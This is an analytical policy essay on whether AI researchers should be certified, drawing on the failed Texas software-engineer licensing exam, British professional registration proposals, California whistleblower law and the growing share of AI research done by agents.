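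Suppose ten people at an AI company are certified, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing to approve a particular release. If the company may ask all ten and they decide independently, it has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one signature (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). A certification law would therefore need a rule against asking one certified person after another until someone signs. For example, listed American companies that change auditors must disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the old auditor.

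### The license that few software engineers wanted

Texas has tried licensing individual software engineers. The state has restricted the professional title "engineer" since 1937, and in June 1998 its engineering board became the first in the United States to accept software engineering as a specialty. *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (Bagert, 2002) reported 44 software engineers with current licenses. People with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip both licensing exams. Opponents had warned that companies would leave Texas, but Bagert, who had advised the board, knew of no evidence that any had.

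The board had asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help with an exam. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing, which it considered premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. It feared that the public would take a license as a guarantee of safe software, which nobody knew how to give. A year later the ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee was too involved in licensing.

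An ACM task force chaired by Knight and Leveson then examined the idea and unanimously rejected it. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which programmers rarely need. After candidates challenged subjective grading, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, a poor way to test judgment about safety-critical software. Updating an exam typically took three years. Above all, nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company, so virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software would not have needed the license.

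Supporters thought they could fix the exam by taking part. Bagert guessed that a national software exam might be ten or more years away, and it took 11. In 2007, the NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies began jointly promoting licensing as a matter of public health and safety. Texas had stopped granting licenses based on experience alone in 2006, so software engineers there had to take an exam in another discipline until the software exam became available in 2013.

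Hardly anyone came. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the number of first-time candidates in exams held once a year.

| Exam | First-time candidates in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software (April sitting) | 15 |

The national examining body, NCEES, reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 it decided to end the software engineering exam after the April 2019 sitting. It reported 81 candidates in five sittings, or about 16 a year. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) and others treat 81 as the final total, but that count leaves out the last two sittings, and another 19 people had registered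 for the first of those.

IEEE-USA partly blamed the fundamentals exam, which candidates had to pass first, because many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. An NCEES official told NSPE that people won't take an exam if state boards aren't regulating the profession. Figures for other fields support him. In 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers held a license, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers. The rate was higher for civil engineers because a licensed engineer has to sign the plans that go to state agencies. The experiment was far too small to show whether licensed programmers would have written safer software.

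### Who wants AI professionals certified now?

In 2024 BCS, the professional body once called the British Computer Society, recommended that every technologist in a high-stakes role, particularly in AI, be a "registered professional" who meets independent standards of ethics, accountability and competence. This is certification in the sense used so far, because a professional body judges the applicants. BCS's chief executive at the time, Rashik Parmar, told Tech Monitor that doctors "can be struck off" and asked why AI professionals shouldn't be licensed too. The comparison holds only if the law or an employer requires the credential, because a doctor who is off the register can't practice, while a programmer without the credential could otherwise keep working.

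BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) comes closer to solving this. It proposes making professional registration a condition of every public-sector technology job, including contract work, so that people who lost their registration would also lose work. In a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults for the report, 85 percent agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow a code, and 82 percent wanted chartered or registered status for high-impact AI roles. The poll shows that the idea is popular but doesn't test whether it works. BCS also has an interest in the proposal because it keeps the register it wants the government to use.

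The IEEE's CertifAIEd program checks AI products for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and offers individuals a credential in assessing systems on those points. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has offered an exam in AI governance since 2024. Both suit people who review or manage AI better than people who train it. Hadley found that earlier ethics certificates from the training companies CertNexus and Udemy were limited in scope and apparently little used.

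Legislators have shown more interest in certifying the people who inspect AI companies than the people who build the models. California's new register of AI auditors and the licenses for outside examiners in the FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would all give credentials only to inspectors. An auditor's license is easier to enforce because a company that must hire a licensed auditor creates the demand that the software exam never had.

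### Is AI research enough like medicine?

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, gave the best-known argument for doubt in a 2019 article, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Doctors broadly share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work on everything from advertising to weapons, have no equivalent of the patient, and mostly work for companies that answer to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of turning its principles into practical rules, and boards and courts that punish doctors who break them. Without any of these supports, an AI code would only state good intentions.

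Like AI developers, civil engineers don't have patients, and their employers want to make money. They have a duty to the public largely because legislators created one. Texas passed its engineering law in 1937, shortly after a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school in New London. A legislature could give AI developers a similar duty, and Mittelstadt didn't rule this out. Hadley reports that Mittelstadt suggested licensing could start with developers of high-risk or public-sector tools, such as facial recognition for the police.

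His point about practical rules is harder to answer. After the New London explosion, Texas could order gas companies to add a smell to their gas so that people would notice a leak. AI researchers agree on some precautions of that kind, such as tamper-proof logs, and an honest exam would cover only those for now.

### Who would need a certificate?

Knight and Leveson asked whether a software license should cover designers, coders, testers, project managers, or even someone who uses a spreadsheet. It is just as unclear who counts as an "AI researcher." The term might include a student who adapts an open-weight model but leave out the engineer who runs the computing cluster and could copy a model's weights.

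Construction law avoids this problem by licensing whoever authorizes the plans, no matter how many people drew them. An AI law could require certification only for those who approve a large training run, sign a model's risk assessment, or allow a test with some safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did in July. A company with 3,000 technical staff might need 30 certified people.

A short list would also limit the economic harm that licensing can do. Almost one in four American jobs now requires a license, according to Hadley, and economists have studied the effects by comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated in 2019 that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17 to 27 percent. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas found in 2023 that it raises wages but reduces employment, and that workers and customers together lose about 12 percent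 of the value they get from the occupation.

Those estimates come from occupations that some states leave unlicensed, where the danger to the public is presumably modest, so they are weak evidence about licensing people who could release a dangerous model. They are still evidence against certifying everyone. A certificate tied to American degrees would be especially harmful, because many AI researchers trained abroad and many good programmers have no computing degree.

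### Would employees take the blame?

Certification makes the person who signs off on a system easy to blame. Knight and Leveson wrote that American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering wasn't a licensed profession. Licensing would remove that protection, and malpractice insurance cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. Juries and insurers, few of whom are engineers, might also decide what counts as good practice.

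Certified individuals would often not deserve the blame for an AI incident. Hadley says that such incidents can rarely be traced to one person or action, and quotes Mittelstadt's remark that "developers will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". If an executive sets a launch date that leaves two days for tests that need a week, the tester who signs off is not the person most at fault.

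Individual certification could easily leave the public worse off, because a company might take less care once it had somebody else to blame. A statute could reduce this risk by keeping the company fully liable whoever signed, and by making it pay for the insurance. It could also cover executives, as British banking law already does. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve a bank's most senior managers in advance, and the bank must certify every year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. BCS also wants chief executives and boards to share accountability with their technical staff.

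### Protecting people who speak up

Employees who raise concerns already run risks. In a BCS survey of 1,304 members in August 2023, 19 percent said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. Of those who answered a question about their employer's support, 41 percent had received none. Of the people without support, 13 percent reported threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs. If only members who had faced a challenge answered that question, that is about 13 people, which is enough to show that retaliation happens but too few to estimate how often.

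California's frontier AI law, as published by FindLaw, bars developers from punishing "covered" employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to silence them. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't list newspapers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

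The rule on evidence favors the employee. Suppose a company fires a safety tester a month after she reports a danger. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

The law is less clear about who is covered. The definition reproduced by FindLaw covers employees "responsible" for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that this could mean a few members of the safety team or a substantial share of the staff, and that a court may have to decide. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. But if a model is dangerous and no law has been broken, only covered employees have the special protection. Contractors,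 who often do the safety testing, have none. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The employee can also sue for damages.

A certificate could fill some of these gaps. The law could cover every certified person, whether employee or contractor, so that nobody would have to guess whether they were protected. It could also protect refusals. California's whistleblower provisions mostly protect people who disclose something, and its general employment law protects those who refuse to take part in something illegal. A researcher who won't sign off on a legal but badly tested release has much less protection. A clear professional rule about testing would give her the kind of argument that Pierce lacked.

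### What a credential could add to the July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a policy expert explained that the signers wanted to be able to slow down later and weren't asking for a pause.

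A first-day copy of the list of signers, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Company leaders signed the letter too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. Even so, 267 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Their reasons may have varied, but if people hesitate to put their names to a letter that their bosses support, they will probably hesitate more to oppose a launch.

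A credential would do little about competition, the main problem the letter raises. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, so executives who feel unable to wait are responding to that pressure rather than lacking ethical standing. Certification would help with competition only if every company needed certified signers who followed the same rules. A manager then couldn't tell a researcher that a competitor would approve the same release, because the competitor's signer would be risking a certificate too. Developers in countries without the rule could still go ahead, which is why the letter calls for an international effort.

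The credential would do more for someone like the researcher with the hacking result. It could make a written answer to her concern a legal right rather than a company policy, and delay the release until another certified person had given one. She could misuse this power, out of excessive caution or in a quarrel with her manager, but capping the delay at a few days would limit the damage.

### When AI does the research

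Certifying individuals would cover a shrinking share of the work of building AI, because AI systems are doing more of it. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding tasks for the software that serves models to users.

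These figures describe tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Handing over these tasks would still change what a certificate covers. Suppose a certified researcher gives her agents 100 three-hour tasks in a week and they complete 46. The agents have done 138 hours of work, more than three people do in a normal week. If she spends five minutes checking each completed task, she spends less than four hours applying her own judgment to that work.

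Somebody might also first notice a worrying jump in a model's abilities while checking training runs, which is among the tasks that agents do best. Whether a person hears about the jump may depend on what she told the agents to report. Fewer people now make such decisions, and each decision affects more work. This weakens the case for certifying everyone who writes code and strengthens the case for certifying the people who assign the agents' tasks, set their access, and decide who reads their logs. Engineering again offers a usable rule, under which an engineer who seals plans is responsible for the work of the assistants who drew them.

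The exam would have to change quickly. On the three-year cycle that Knight and Leveson described, a question written in March 2026 about which tasks an agent can safely do would stay in use until 2029, even though the agents' success rate had doubled by October.
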